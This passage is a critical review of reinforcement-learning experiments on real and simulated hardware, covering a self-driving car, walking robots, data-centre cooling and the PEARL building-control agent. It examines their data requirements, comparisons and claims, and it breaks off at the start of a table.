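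Learning from raw images took 35 attempts and 37 minutes, after which the driver had to intervene once on the route. Kendall and colleagues also added a network that compressed each image into a short list of numbers, trained on images the car collected during a few attempts at random driving. With this network, the agent learned to drive the whole route without an intervention in 11 attempts and 15 minutes. A car that drove straight at constant speed needed 11 interventions, and one that acted at random needed 34. These figures are for the best run of each kind, and Kendall and colleagues don't report how often training failed.

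In the 15-minute run, the car covered only 196 metres during training, less than the length of the road. Updating the networks took up much of the time, about 25 seconds after each attempt, while the driver repositioned the car.

Kendall and colleagues had built a simulator of country roads and used it to choose the algorithm's learning rates, the number of updates after each attempt and the rule for ending an attempt. The car's networks still started from random values and were not trained on simulated driving, so the agent had no prior data in the narrow sense. But the 15 minutes don't include the simulated runs used to choose those settings. Someone with an unfamiliar machine and no simulator would have to borrow settings from elsewhere or find them by trial and error on the machine itself.

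### Robots that learn to walk

Walking robots fall over while they learn, and each fall can damage the motors. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) trained a Minitaur, a small robot with four legs and eight motors. The agent sensed the motor angles and the body's motion, and set a target position for each motor. A motion-capture system tracked the robot's position so that the reward could be calculated. After about 400 attempts in roughly two hours, the robot could walk on flat ground and cope with obstacles it had not met in training. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) reports 160,000 steps of experience.

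Haarnoja and colleagues wanted to avoid the kind of tuning for which Kendall and colleagues had used a simulator. Their algorithm rewards the agent for varying its actions as well as for walking, so that it keeps exploring. Normally, someone has to find the right balance between the two for each task, and every test run on a robot costs hours and wear. Haarnoja and colleagues instead set a minimum average randomness $\mathcal{H}$ and have the agent solve

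$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\right]\ge\mathcal{H}\ \text{ for every } t.$$

The weight on randomness rises automatically when the policy becomes too predictable and falls when the policy is more random than necessary. The agent can therefore act almost deterministically in situations where it has learned what works, as long as it experiments enough in others.

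A person still had to put the robot back whenever it fell or ran out of floor. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) said that experiment needed hundreds of interventions in a single training run, and set out to remove them. They had the same type of robot learn forward and backward walking at the same time. Before each attempt, a simple scheduler chose whichever direction pointed towards the centre of the training area. Even a poor policy could keep the robot inside the area this way, because after 10 to 20 attempts the robot would usually move at least a centimetre in the right direction.

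To reduce falls, Ha and colleagues required the body to stay, on average, within 15 degrees of level front to back and 30 degrees side to side. The agent learns to predict how each action affects its margin within these limits, and it gives that margin more weight whenever its behaviour breaks them. The method makes falls much rarer but doesn't rule them out, because the agent learns these predictions from its own experience and has to tip over a few times to discover what causes tipping.

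The robot learned both gaits in 1.5 hours, with about 60,000 steps for each. (Jeen gives 90 minutes for the experiment by Haarnoja and colleagues and 120 for this one, which roughly swaps the original figures.) Nobody had to touch the robot in two of the three runs, and in the third a person freed it from a corner twice. The same system also learned on a soft mattress and on a doormat with crevices. When Ha and colleagues added turning left and right, it needed 320,000 steps for the four skills together.

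Smith and colleagues cut the time to 20 minutes in *A Walk in the Park* (2022), including about 17 minutes of data and the time spent resetting and turning the robot. After five minutes their four-legged robot could inch forward unsteadily. After ten it took large strides but could not keep its balance, and after 15 it had settled into a more cautious gait. It needed no more than about 20,000 steps on any of the surfaces, one of which was memory foam that it first had to climb out of. Jeen attributes the speed of the walking experiments to many network updates per step of experience and to techniques that keep the networks' estimates stable. Ha and colleagues likewise credit their improvement over the earlier experiment to updating the policy at every step.

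In *DayDreamer* (2022), a four-legged robot learned a harder task in an hour. It started on its back and had to roll over, stand up and walk. A robot that can get up by itself needs less help from people. The agent used a world model, which compresses the sensor readings and predicts how the compressed description will change. This let the agent improve its policy on predicted as well as real experience.

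A robot can train with hardly any falls if it doesn't start from nothing. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022), a robot spent 45 minutes learning a more efficient gait and 29 minutes learning to walk with its feet close together, without falling. A separate safety policy protected it throughout. In a third task, balancing on two legs, it fell fewer than five times, but it had already practised in simulation.

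More recent research on legged robots often combines simulation with learning on the hardware. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) is about agents that start in a simulator and continue on the robot, and *SHOES* (2026) is about adapting legged robots to their hardware after training in simulation. Both cite *A Walk in the Park*. Combining simulation with learning on the hardware may be more practical for a robot that many laboratories can simulate, but it requires a simulator. It is unclear whether anyone has since taught a robot to walk from nothing in less than 20 minutes.

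### A data-centre floor

The experiment closest to Jeen's buildings took place on the server floor of a large Google data centre. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic, Lu and colleagues let an agent explore for three hours and then control the floor's cooling.

Servers stand in rows, drawing in air from a cold aisle on one side and blowing it out into a hot aisle on the other. Dozens of air-handling units cool the hot air with chilled water and return it to the cold aisles. The agent controlled each unit's fan speed and how far its water valve opened.

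The agent measured the temperature in the cold aisles, the difference in air pressure between neighbouring aisles, and the temperature of the air entering and leaving each unit. It also measured two things it couldn't control, the temperature of the incoming water and the power drawn by the servers. It aimed to keep the cold-aisle temperature and the pressure difference close to their upper limits without exceeding them, while using as little fan power and water as possible.

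Until then, each unit had its own hand-tuned controller, which kept the air leaving the unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the incoming water. The controllers acted independently, so some units could do very little while others ran at full capacity. Another layer of software corrected these imbalances using rules of thumb. Setting up the cooling for a new floor this way typically took weeks.

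During the three hours of exploration, every fan speed and valve opening followed a random walk. Every 30 seconds the agent changed each setting $u$ by a random amount $v_t$ between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$, and stopped at the edge of an allowed range:

$$u_{t+1}=\max\left(u_{\min},\ \min\left(u_{\max},\ u_t+v_t\right)\right).$$

Each change was limited because large changes can wear out the hardware. Jeen later used simulated buildings to compare PEARL's exploration with this kind of random walk.

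The agent fitted a linear dynamics model,

$$x_t=\sum_{k=1}^{5}A_k\,x_{t-k}+\sum_{k=1}^{5}B_k\,u_{t-k}+C\,d_{t-1},$$

where $x$ contains the measured temperatures and pressures, $u$ the fan and valve settings, and $d$ the water temperature and server power. The model uses the last five steps, or two and a half minutes, because the effects of a change take time to appear and the sensors don't capture the full state.

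Three hours provide only 360 steps, which would be far too few for a general model of this size. With 100 state variables and 100 settings, for example, each state variable would have 1,000 coefficients even without those for $d$. Lazic and colleagues reduced the number of coefficients by using the layout of the floor. The model predicts the air pressure at each point from pressures and fan speeds near at most the ten closest units, and the temperature in a cold aisle from conditions around the six closest. Because the layout repeats, similar places share coefficients, so a single step provides many examples of each relationship. This is the same kind of saving as in the row of ten rooms.

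After exploring, the agent used model-predictive control and replanned every 30 seconds. It minimised a weighted sum of squares that penalised deviations from the target temperatures and pressures, as well as any fan speed or valve opening above the minimum. The agent kept updating its model, but only with steps where its prediction error was more than twice the usual, so that long periods of steady operation would not outweigh the more informative data.

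To find out how much the exploration mattered, Lazic and colleagues trained the same kind of model on three sets of data and let each version run the cooling for about a day. The first set came from the three hours of random exploration. The second was a week of records from the existing controllers, 56 times as much data. The third came from three hours in which the agent always took the action its current model predicted to be best. By the agent's own cost formula, the average cost was 110.2 with the exploration data, 117.9 with the controllers' records and 140.4 with the third set, counting only the times and cooling units where temperature and pressure were close to target.

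Three hours of deliberate exploration were more useful than a week of prior data. The existing controllers kept the leaving air temperature at a fixed offset from the water temperature, so a model trained on their records may learn that offset instead of the effect of the valves. A linear agent that never departs from one policy has the same problem. An owner who logs a building's ordinary operation for a season before installing an agent could have a large dataset and still not know how the equipment responds.

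Lazic and colleagues then compared a day of the agent's control with a week of the existing controllers, giving both the same kind of temperature target. The agent's cost was 18 per cent lower by its own formula and 6 per cent lower in money. When the agent controlled the temperature of the cold aisles directly, which the existing controllers could not do, it saved 9.3 per cent. The claim that the method could save about 9 per cent of the cost of cooling the server floor is based on this result.

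Lazic and colleagues estimate a potential saving of 9 per cent in the cost of fan power and water on one floor. Jeen overstates this as a reduction of about 10 per cent in the energy consumption of data centres. The estimate comes from short tests and leaves out the times and units where temperature or pressure was far from target. Lazic and colleagues acknowledge that a precise figure would require longer experiments. The agent's advantage came mainly from periods of heavy load. It did worse than the existing controllers when the water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded, with a cost of 106.4 against 95.3.

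Lazic and colleagues fitted their model without historical data, but past records informed the safe range for exploration, so their description of the system as requiring no historical data is only partly true. For a site without records, they suggest starting with a conservative range and gradually widening it, but they did not test this. It would probably take longer than three hours, and someone would still need to know a safe starting setting. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn to control a data center floor without fitting its model to prior data, but it does not show that the agent can explore safely without past records.

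Three reviewers for the NIPS conference (2018) generally welcomed the paper as an application. Two noted that it added little to existing methods, and one pointed out that Zhou and colleagues had already combined random exploration with model-predictive control in a data centre in 2012. Another asked for a comparison with earlier work by DeepMind. A direct comparison would not have been easy, because DeepMind's system adjusted the central water supply rather than the units on the floor.

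One reviewer objected that the incoming water was at a different temperature when the agent used the model trained on data without exploration, which could have distorted the comparison. The paper partly answers this by splitting the results by water temperature and server load. The model trained with exploration data had the lowest cost in all four combinations. However, each model ran for only about a day, and the split uses only two bands for each quantity.

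The same reviewer asked whether the agent monitored temperatures at critical points while it explored or only limited its changes. The paper describes limits on the settings and on how fast they could change, but no monitor to interrupt exploration if an aisle overheated. Such limits don't guarantee a safe temperature, because a fan speed adequate for a light load may be too low for a heavy one.

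### Easy tasks or good methods?

Jeen argues that such results reflect the relative simplicity of the tasks more than the broad usefulness of the methods. He writes that swinging up a pole involves few variables, and that following a lane requires little more than keeping straight and pressing gently on the accelerator. In the data centre, the agent only had to cool as little as possible within generous limits. He doesn't make a similar argument about walking.

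| Experiment | What the agent sensed and set | Learning time on the equipment | Resets and supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart (Deisenroth and colleagues) | 4 numbers; 1 force | 17.5 seconds | Automatic learning over a handful of trials |
| Stacking blocks (Deisenroth and colleagues) | 3 coordinates; 4 motors | 50 seconds per block | Autonomous |
| Following a lane (Kendall and colleagues) | Camera image, speed and steering angle; steering and target speed | 37 minutes, or 15 with compressed images | Safety driver ended attempts and reset the car |
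| Walking (Haarnoja and colleagues) | Motor angles and body motion; 8 motors | About 2 hours | Hundreds of interventions by a person |
| Walking forwards and backwards (Ha and colleagues) | Same type of robot | 1.5 hours for both | None in two runs, two in the third |
| Walking (*A Walk in the Park*) | Four-legged robot | 20 minutes | Resets included in the time |
| Rolling over, standing and walking (*DayDreamer*) | Four-legged robot | 1 hour | Robot learned to get up |
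| Cooling a server floor (Lazic and colleagues) | Dozens of temperatures and pressures; 2 settings on each of dozens of units | 3 hours | Preset limits on every setting |

The number of variables doesn't explain why some systems took more steps to learn than others. The data centre had by far the most settings to control, yet the agent learned from 360 steps. The robot arm took about 100 steps for each block, while the walking robots needed between 20,000 and 160,000. The data centre was easy to learn because it behaved almost linearly within a narrow range and because people had told the agent which variables could affect which. This supports Jeen's view that the task was simple, but part of the simplicity came from prior knowledge.

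The methods clearly mattered too, since some of the largest improvements came on an unchanged task. Using its margins of error raised PILCO's success rate in learning the simulated swing-up from zero to about 95 per cent. On the same road, compressing the images cut the learning time from 37 minutes to 15. With the same type of robot, Ha and colleagues needed less than half as many steps per gait as Haarnoja and colleagues, and almost no human help.

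Jeen's claim about how broadly useful these methods are is better supported, although PILCO worked on both the cart and the arm with the same modelling assumptions, and others have used it to control an engine's throttle valve. But the policies were narrow. PILCO needed a new one for each block, and Ha and colleagues' robot needed one for each direction. Kendall and colleagues trained and tested their car on the same 250 metres of road, and they could discard an attempt if another driver wanted to use it.

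The tasks also tolerated failure. A pole can drop any number of times without harm, and the car had a driver ready to take over. Jeen contrasts lane-following with crossing a complex intersection, which would be harder to learn. Even if it were just as easy, few people would let an agent practise there from random actions, because one failed attempt could kill someone. The server floor was the only one of these systems in commercial use while the agent learned, and the agent had to stay within limits that people had set using past records.

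## Can an agent heat and cool a building it has no data from?

The data-centre agent had help that an agent in an unfamiliar building may lack, including limits based on past records. In *Low Emission Building Control with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen, Abate and Cullen (2023) gave an agent less help with a more common task, heating and cooling ordinary buildings, which they say accounts for 31 per cent of global energy use. Their agent, PEARL (Probabilistic Emission-Abating Reinforcement Learning), explores a simulated building for three hours and then controls it for a year. Jeen presents the same experiments in his thesis.

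### Three simulated buildings

The buildings come from Energym, an open-source library of building simulations. The Mixed-Use building in Athens has a floor area of 566 square metres. Every ten minutes, the agent reads 37 measurements from it and chooses 12 settings. Eight of the settings are room thermostats, and the other four are the air flow and supply temperature of two air-handling units. The Office, also in Athens, covers 643 square metres and gives the agent 56 measurements and 14 thermostats. The Seminar Centre in Billund, Denmark, covers 1,278 square metres and gives it 59 measurements and 18 thermostats. In these last two buildings, the agent controls only the thermostats.

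The aim is to cut carbon emissions, which is slightly different from saving energy. Running a heat pump for an hour causes twice the emissions if the grid emits 600 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour instead of 300. Because a building stores heat in its air and walls, an agent can cut emissions by heating before the grid becomes dirtier, even if it uses no less energy overall.

The reward for each step combines emissions with a penalty for discomfort:

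$$r_t=-\phi\,E_t\,C_t-\theta\sum_i d_{i,t}^{\,2}.$$

Here $E_t$ is the energy used, $C_t$ is the grid's carbon intensity, and $d_{i,t}$ is how many degrees zone $i$ is outside the 19 to 24 °C range. The constants $\phi$ and $\theta$ set the relative weights of the two parts. A zone at 20 °C adds no penalty, and one at 17 °C adds four times the penalty of one at 18 °C. PEARL has this formula from the start, but to plan ahead it must predict the weather and the carbon intensity as well as the building's response.

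### How PEARL plans

PEARL builds on PETS, a model-based method that Chua and colleagues published in 2018. Its dynamics model consists of five neural networks, which start with random weights. Each takes recent measurements and a proposed group of settings, and predicts every measurement ten minutes later. For each measurement it gives a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. If the true value turns out to be $s'$, training adjusts the network to reduce

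$$\frac{(s'-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\sigma.$$

This loss discourages both overconfidence and vagueness. If a prediction is wrong by 1 degree, the loss is 0.5 when the network gave a standard deviation of 1 degree, 10.9 when it gave 0.2, and 1.6 when it gave 5.

A single network can still make a confident but wrong prediction for a situation missing from its training data, which is why there are five. Each starts from different weights and trains on a different part of the data. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where they are scarce. PILCO, the agent that learned to swing up a pole, instead got its margins of error from a Gaussian process, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of transitions. Jeen considers Gaussian processes impractical beyond a few thousand transitions, and a building controller that acts every ten minutes collects 1,008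 a week.

PEARL uses the networks to score plans for the next five hours, or 30 steps. It makes ten copies of the current state, called particles, and assigns each one to a network for the whole plan. At every step, it draws each particle's next state at random from its network's prediction. The plan's score is the average reward over all particles. This procedure, known as trajectory sampling, accounts for both the randomness each network predicts and the disagreement between networks.

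A plan for the Mixed-Use building contains 360 numbers, 12 settings for each of 30 steps, so PEARL can't try every possibility. It searches with a method called model predictive path integral control, or MPPI. It draws 25 plans at random from a bell-shaped distribution, scores them and keeps the best few. If $\Gamma_i$ is one of these plans and $G_i$ its score, PEARL gives it the weight $w_i=e^{\tau G_i}$, where $\tau$ sets how strongly the better plans count, and calculates a new mean and spread:

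$$\mu_{\text{new}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\Gamma_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad \sigma_{\text{new}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i(\Gamma_i-\mu_{\text{new}})^2}{\sum_i w_i}}.$$

Suppose a plan were a single thermostat setting, and the two best candidates were 20 degrees with a score of −2 and 22 degrees with a score of −4. With $\tau=0.5$, the new mean is 20.5 degrees and the new spread is 0.9, so most of the next draws fall between 19.6 and 21.4 degrees. After five rounds, PEARL applies the first group of settings from the mean plan, then plans again ten minutes later.

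This takes it 0.87 seconds per decision in the Mixed-Use building, about 41 times as long as the fastest agent in the experiments. With ten minutes between decisions, the delay doesn't matter.

### Three hours to explore

During the commissioning period, PEARL uses the same planner but searches for plans whose total reward varies most from particle to particle, because their consequences are the most uncertain. It retrains its networks after every step. The first few choices are close to random, since the differences between the networks' predictions are arbitrary before they have seen any data.

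PEARL's search uses the variance of the predicted reward, which probably affects where it explores. Inside the comfort range the temperature penalty is zero, so uncertainty about whether a room will be at 20 or 22 degrees adds no variance. Outside the range the penalty grows with the square of the error. A search for uncertain rewards should therefore favour plans that might make rooms too hot or too cold. This may be a good way to learn the limits, but it could be unpleasant for the occupants. Jeen doesn't score these three hours or report the temperatures during them.

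After commissioning, PEARL plans for the highest expected reward. It keeps recording transitions and retrains once a day for the rest of the year.

### What happened in the three buildings

Jeen compared PEARL with five other controllers. One was a rule-based controller that adjusts each thermostat to keep its zone near 22 degrees. Three were learning agents that, like PEARL, had no prior data: soft actor-critic (SAC), the type of model-free algorithm used to train the Minitaur robot to walk; proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another popular model-free algorithm; and MPC-DNN, a model-based agent with a simpler network and planner than PEARL's. The fifth, called the oracle, was a SAC agent that had already trained in the same building for ten simulated years, with settings tuned to it.

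The table shows each controller's emissions over the year in tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the share of days on which the building's mean temperature was below 19 or above 24 degrees. Jeen calls these days temperature infractions. The figures for the learning agents without prior data are averages of three runs.

| Controller | Mixed-Use | Office | Seminar Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 68.09 t; 2.47% | 9.61 t; 1.64% | 19.74 t; 0% |
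| PPO | 48.80 t; 48.49% | 12.14 t; 31.51% | 20.01 t; 51.23% |
| SAC | 48.80 t; 0% | 11.87 t; 6.58% | 20.37 t; 29.32% |
| MPC-DNN | 48.03 t; 13.42% | 11.93 t; 9.86% | 20.44 t; 49.13% |
| PEARL | 46.67 t; 0.55% | 10.45 t; 1.52% | 20.02 t; 0% |
| Oracle (pre-trained) | 45.49 t; 0% | 8.08 t; 2.47% | 19.75 t; 0% |

In the Mixed-Use building, PEARL emitted 31.5 per cent less than the rule-based controller and missed the temperature range on about two days, compared with nine for the rule-based controller. It emitted 8.7 per cent more in the Office and 1.4 per cent more in the Seminar Centre.

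PEARL was much more dependable than the other three agents that started without data. It missed the temperature range on at most 2 per cent of days in any building. PPO missed it on 32 to 51 per cent of days, and MPC-DNN missed it on almost half the days in the Seminar Centre. SAC did well in the Mixed-Use building but missed the range on 29 per cent of days in the Seminar Centre. PEARL also had the best reward of the four agents in every building, and its total penalty in the Office was a fifth of SAC's.

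The three runs varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.09 tonnes for PEARL in the Mixed-Use building. But every run used the same building and weather, so the variation came only from the agent's random numbers. A colder winter or a different building could change the result far more.

### How good was the rule-based controller?

SAC also started without data, and it cut emissions in the Mixed-Use building by 28 per cent with no infractions. PEARL emitted only 4.4 per cent less than SAC. All four agents without prior data emitted between 28 and 31 per cent less than the rule-based controller, although they differed greatly in how well they controlled the temperature. Since even the poorer agents made similar savings, the rule-based controller probably wastes a lot of energy.

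SAC's result is also surprising because model-free methods often need ten million steps of experience. A year of ten-minute steps is only 52,560, yet SAC kept the building's daily mean temperature within range throughout. This suggests that the Mixed-Use building was fairly easy to control.

The details of the rule-based controller support this. It raises the thermostat by half a degree if a zone is at 21.2 degrees or below, lowers it by half a degree if the zone is at 22.8 or above, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. It doesn't use the carbon intensity or the comfort range, which allows 19 degrees in winter and 24 in summer.

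In a crude model, a house loses heat in proportion to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature. On a 10-degree day, lowering the thermostat from 22 degrees to 19 reduces that difference from 12 degrees to 9, which would cut the heat needed by 25 per cent without a learning agent. A fairer comparison would include a rule that sets a lower target temperature in winter and a higher one in summer.

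The learning agents may have had another advantage in the Mixed-Use building, where they controlled the air flow from the air-handling units as well as the thermostats. The rule that Jeen describes only changes temperature settings. If the rule-based controller left the air flow at a fixed rate, an agent could have saved energy just by reducing it.

The building also had much higher emissions to cut. Under the rule-based controller it emitted about 120 kilograms of carbon dioxide per square metre a year, compared with 15 in the Office, though both buildings are in Athens. These figures don't show how much of the saving came from air flow, lower or higher thermostat settings, or shifting consumption to cleaner hours. Jeen could have separated these effects by adding two or three better rules to the comparison.

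### Why did PEARL do worse in the Office?

Jeen's explanation for the difference between the buildings is that simple rules are good enough when an agent can only change thermostats. Controlling the air flow complicates the problem, which gives a learning agent an opportunity to do better. He infers that such agents may only be worth installing in buildings with sufficiently complex controls.

This is hard to accept because the oracle made a substantial saving in the Office with control of the same thermostats. It emitted 8.08 tonnes, 16 per cent less than the rule-based controller and 23 per cent less than PEARL.

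Although the oracle had slightly more infractions than either of them, it does not seem to have saved energy at the expense of comfort. The reward includes a penalty for discomfort, and the oracle's total penalty was less than half of PEARL's.

Jeen writes that the oracle's performance is surprisingly close to PEARL's, citing differences in emissions of 2.5 per cent in the Seminar Centre and 1.3 per cent in the Mixed-Use building. According to his table, these two figures are the wrong way round. The text also omits the Office, where the difference was largest. The earlier paper cautions that the oracle may not have found the best possible policy either, in which case PEARL was even further from it.

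PEARL also shifted power use most clearly in the Office. On the day that Jeen illustrates, it used the least power in the early morning and late evening, when the grid was dirtiest. A carbon-aware controller should do this, but over the whole year PEARL still caused more emissions there than a rule that ignores how dirty the grid is.

We can learn little about any of the controllers from the Seminar Centre. Jeen says the cold weather leaves little room for improvement because it requires heating for most of the year, but this can't be the whole explanation. In the crude house model, holding 19 degrees instead of 22 when it is 5 degrees outside would save 18 per cent of the heat, yet in the Seminar Centre even the oracle emitted as much as the rule-based controller. The highest and lowest total emissions there differ by less than 4 per cent, although PPO missed the temperature range on half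 the days. Either the heating ran near its limit whatever the agent chose, or most of the emissions came from something the thermostats barely affected.

### Eighteen transitions

Three hours of ten-minute steps give PEARL 18 transitions. The data-centre agent collected 360 in the same time.

A general linear model of the Mixed-Use building would have 49 unknown numbers for each measurement it predicts, one for each of the 37 measurements and 12 settings. To determine them, the agent would need at least 49 transitions, which take more than eight hours to collect, even if every transition were perfectly accurate and informative. The Office would need 70 transitions and the Seminar Centre 77. PEARL's networks are far more flexible than a linear model, with well over 100,000 adjustable numbers each. The agent doesn't have to determine all of them to make useful predictions, but 18 transitions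 contain far too little information to describe how a building with a dozen controls behaves.

Jeen confirmed this by varying the commissioning period from 0 to 72 hours and measuring how well the model then predicted 100 sequences of states and actions that another controller had produced. The model became noticeably better than a network with random weights only after 72 hours, when it had 432 transitions.

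This conflicts with the published paper's abstract, where Jeen and colleagues claim that PEARL needs only brief exploration to learn a model that works well. Jeen is more careful in the thesis, noting that PEARL could still reduce emissions and keep the building comfortable after three hours of commissioning, even though its predictions were worse than after 72 hours.

Jeen doesn't explain how, but the length of the experiment is probably a large part of the answer. PEARL has 144 transitions after one day, and after three it has as many as a 72-hour commissioning period would have provided. A few days of poor control at the start have little effect on a year's emissions. In tests of an earlier version of PEARL, the length of the commissioning period made little difference to the model's accuracy after a few days of normal operation. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an agent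 can learn during its first weeks in a building than that it can learn in three hours. Jeen would have to report the first few days separately to show how PEARL behaves when it has just started.

The same test compared PEARL's exploration with the random walk that Lazic and colleagues used in the data centre. Models trained on the random walk's data were on average no better than random networks, however long the agent explored. Jeen concludes that heading for uncertain states is a better way to explore.

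That may be right, but the test put the random walk at a disadvantage. On the server floor, three hours of random exploration were enough for useful control because the agent took many more steps and fitted a linear model that reflected the layout. Jeen used large neural networks with no built-in knowledge of the layout. In his description, the random-walk agent also updates its model when the number of steps reaches the batch size, which is the number of transitions the network processes together. PEARL's batch size was 32. If the random-walk agent used the same batch size, its three hours ended before it made any update. This could explain the poor results for short periods, though not for the longest ones.

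The main comparison also lacks a linear model. Jeen says that the linear model Lazic and colleagues chose made learning faster but limited performance, because buildings don't behave linearly. This is a reasonable argument for neural networks once there is plenty of data, but a simpler model might do better in the first days, when PEARL has only a few hundred transitions. Jeen could have tested this by giving a linear model the same planner and the same year in each building.

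### Which parts of PEARL mattered?

Jeen ran four versions of PEARL in the Mixed-Use building for a year to find out why it did better than MPC-DNN. Each version paired a network that either did or didn't estimate its own margin of error with one of two planners, MPPI or random shooting. Random shooting scores a group of random plans and uses the best one, while MPPI improves its plans over further rounds.

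| | Networks without margins of error | Networks with margins of error |
|---|---|---|
| Random shooting | −711,000 | −730,000 |
| MPPI | −528,000 | −565,000 |

The numbers are mean daily rewards, so values closer to zero are better. The oracle scored −477,000.

MPPI reduced the penalty by about a quarter with either type of network. PEARL did slightly better without the margins of error. Jeen says this surprised him because it contradicts a lot of earlier research. He still recommends including the margins because they add little training time and might help in other settings.

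PILCO had needed its margins of error. The results can be reconciled because PEARL represents uncertainty in two ways and Jeen removed only one of them. Even when each of PEARL's five networks predicts a single number, their predictions will still vary widely for a plan that leads somewhere unfamiliar. Without its margins of error, PILCO had no way to recognise unfamiliar situations. Mistakes are also less serious in the buildings than with the pole. If PEARL makes a bad prediction, a room becomes a little too warm, and PEARL can correct it ten minutes later.

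The comparison of planners may exaggerate MPPI's advantage. Each planner considered 25 candidate plans at a time, but MPPI repeated this for five rounds, examining 125 plans per decision. If random shooting examined only 25, as the settings suggest, some of MPPI's improvement came from more computation. Each plan contains 360 numbers, so 25 random attempts cover very few of the possible plans.

The four versions don't fully explain why PEARL outperforms MPC-DNN. Jeen names the networks and the planner as the two differences between them, so PEARL with random shooting and without margins of error should perform about as well as MPC-DNN. It scored −711,000, while MPC-DNN scored −1,120,000, a gap more than twice the improvement from MPPI.

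The lists of settings show that MPC-DNN also has one network where PEARL has five, and no commissioning period. One or both of these differences may have mattered more than the planner. Exploration might therefore be more important than the test of prediction accuracy suggests, perhaps because PEARL learns something about extreme settings from its early experiments that it wouldn't learn from ordinary operation. Jeen didn't test PEARL for a year without commissioning, so it is impossible to tell.

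### Was the building comfortable, and was it safe?

An infraction occurs when the temperature, averaged over all rooms and the whole day, is outside 19 to 24 degrees. A day would count as comfortable if half the rooms were at 16 degrees and half at 26, or if the whole building was at 17 degrees for 12 hours and 25 for the other 12, because the mean is 21 in both cases.

The measure is so lenient that an agent might pass it by choosing thermostat settings at random. The permitted settings run from 16 to 26 degrees and average 21. Across a dozen rooms and 144 steps a day, random high and low settings would mostly cancel out, provided the heating and cooling could keep up. PPO's poor results show that an agent can still fail, but it probably has to favour settings that are too high or too low for many hours at a time.

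The reward is a stricter measure because it penalises each zone separately at each step, so we can use it to check whether rooms left the comfort range on days without an infraction. In the Mixed-Use building, the oracle had a penalty of 477,000 and emitted 45.49 tonnes. The emissions part of the penalty is proportional to the tonnes emitted, so it was at most about 10,500 per tonne. SAC emitted 48.80 tonnes, which accounts for at most 512,000 of its 602,000 penalty. If Jeen scored both agents with the same formula, at least 90,000 of SAC's penalty came from rooms outside the comfort range, even though SAC had no infractions. The same calculation gives at least 87,000 for PEARL, or 15 per cent of its total penalty.

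Jeen doesn't give a reward for the rule-based controller. The omission matters because the earlier paper describes the reward as the primary measure of an agent's performance. A rule that aims for 22 degrees in every zone may have kept individual rooms within the range much more consistently than PEARL. If so, it provided more comfort than PEARL in the Mixed-Use building, though with higher emissions, and would compare even better in the other two buildings.

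The abstract of the paper's first version, from June 2022, described PEARL's control of buildings as "safe". Jeen and colleagues left the word out of the abstract they published in 2023. The change was justified, because the experiments don't test safety. The reward has no term for equipment wear or frozen pipes, and no person or program checks PEARL's choices before it applies them.

Much of the protection comes from the simulated building. In the Mixed-Use building, Energym has a low-level control loop that keeps each room close to its thermostat setting. PEARL can choose an unsuitable temperature, but it can't leave a heater running until a room reaches 40 degrees. In the other two buildings PEARL also chooses only thermostat settings, between 16 and 26 degrees, so something else must be switching the heating on and off. This design is sensible, and a real installation would probably work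 the same way. But PEARL is only choosing settings for controllers that already work, which is much easier than learning to control the heaters and valves directly.

The simulation makes PEARL's task easier in other ways. It supplies every measurement on time, whereas real sensors fail or lose their connection. It also supplies many measurements, and Jeen doesn't test how PEARL would perform with fewer. An owner who had to install several dozen sensors before switching PEARL on would lose some of the advantage of not needing data.

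### Claims and later work

In the introduction to the building chapter, Jeen writes that PEARL can reduce annual emissions by about 30 per cent compared with a rule-based controller, but it did so in only one of the three buildings. The published abstract is more precise, stating that PEARL outperformed the existing controller once and giving 31 per cent as the largest reduction. Jeen also describes PEARL as able to generalise across varied types of building, which is true of its temperature control but not of its emissions savings. It kept the daily mean temperature under control in all three buildings with the same settings. This is a real achievement for an agent that began with random networks, and none of the other agents without prior data managed it.

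In the final chapter of the thesis, he says that the model PEARL learns in its 180 minutes of data collection is good enough for emission-efficient control of a building, but that "we cannot expect this to hold for more complicated systems". Given the model accuracy results, even the claim about buildings holds only if the agent can keep learning after those three hours.

The thesis added no new buildings to the paper's experiments. At about the same time, Goldfeder and Sipple (2024) were also trying to reduce energy use and emissions, but with the kind of data and simulation that Jeen set out to do without. Their *Real-World Data and Calibrated Simulation Suite for Offline Training of Reinforcement Learning* provides data from real buildings and a calibrated simulator, so that agents can train before they control anything.

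Other researchers can investigate many of the open questions about PEARL without a real building, because Jeen, Abate and Cullen (2022) published their code with instructions for repeating the main experiments. They could add a rule-based controller that changes its target with the season and turns down the air flow, calculate its reward with the same formula, and count every hour in which a room is outside the comfort range. If PEARL still performed better in the Mixed-Use building, the case for installing it there would be much stronger.

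## What makes a setting simple enough, and do real buildings qualify?

Jeen suggests that buildings may be simple enough for an agent to control without pre-training, but he doesn't define "simple enough". A list by Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, provides the material for a definition. They set out nine reasons why agents that excel in simulation rarely reach real products. An agent may have to:

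- learn from fixed logs of another controller
- learn on the real system from few samples
- handle many continuous variables
- respect safety limits
- cope with conditions that are hidden or keep changing
- pursue an aim that nobody has fully specified
- explain itself to the people who run the system
- decide quickly enough
- tolerate delays between an action, its measured effect and its reward

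In a follow-up paper, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) built these difficulties into simulated control tasks and tested how they affect learning algorithms.

An agent without prior data has no logs, so it avoids the difficulty of learning from them, but its shortage of samples is worse. For most of the other challenges, the opposite condition makes a setting easier.

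### Seven conditions

| Condition | Challenges behind it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
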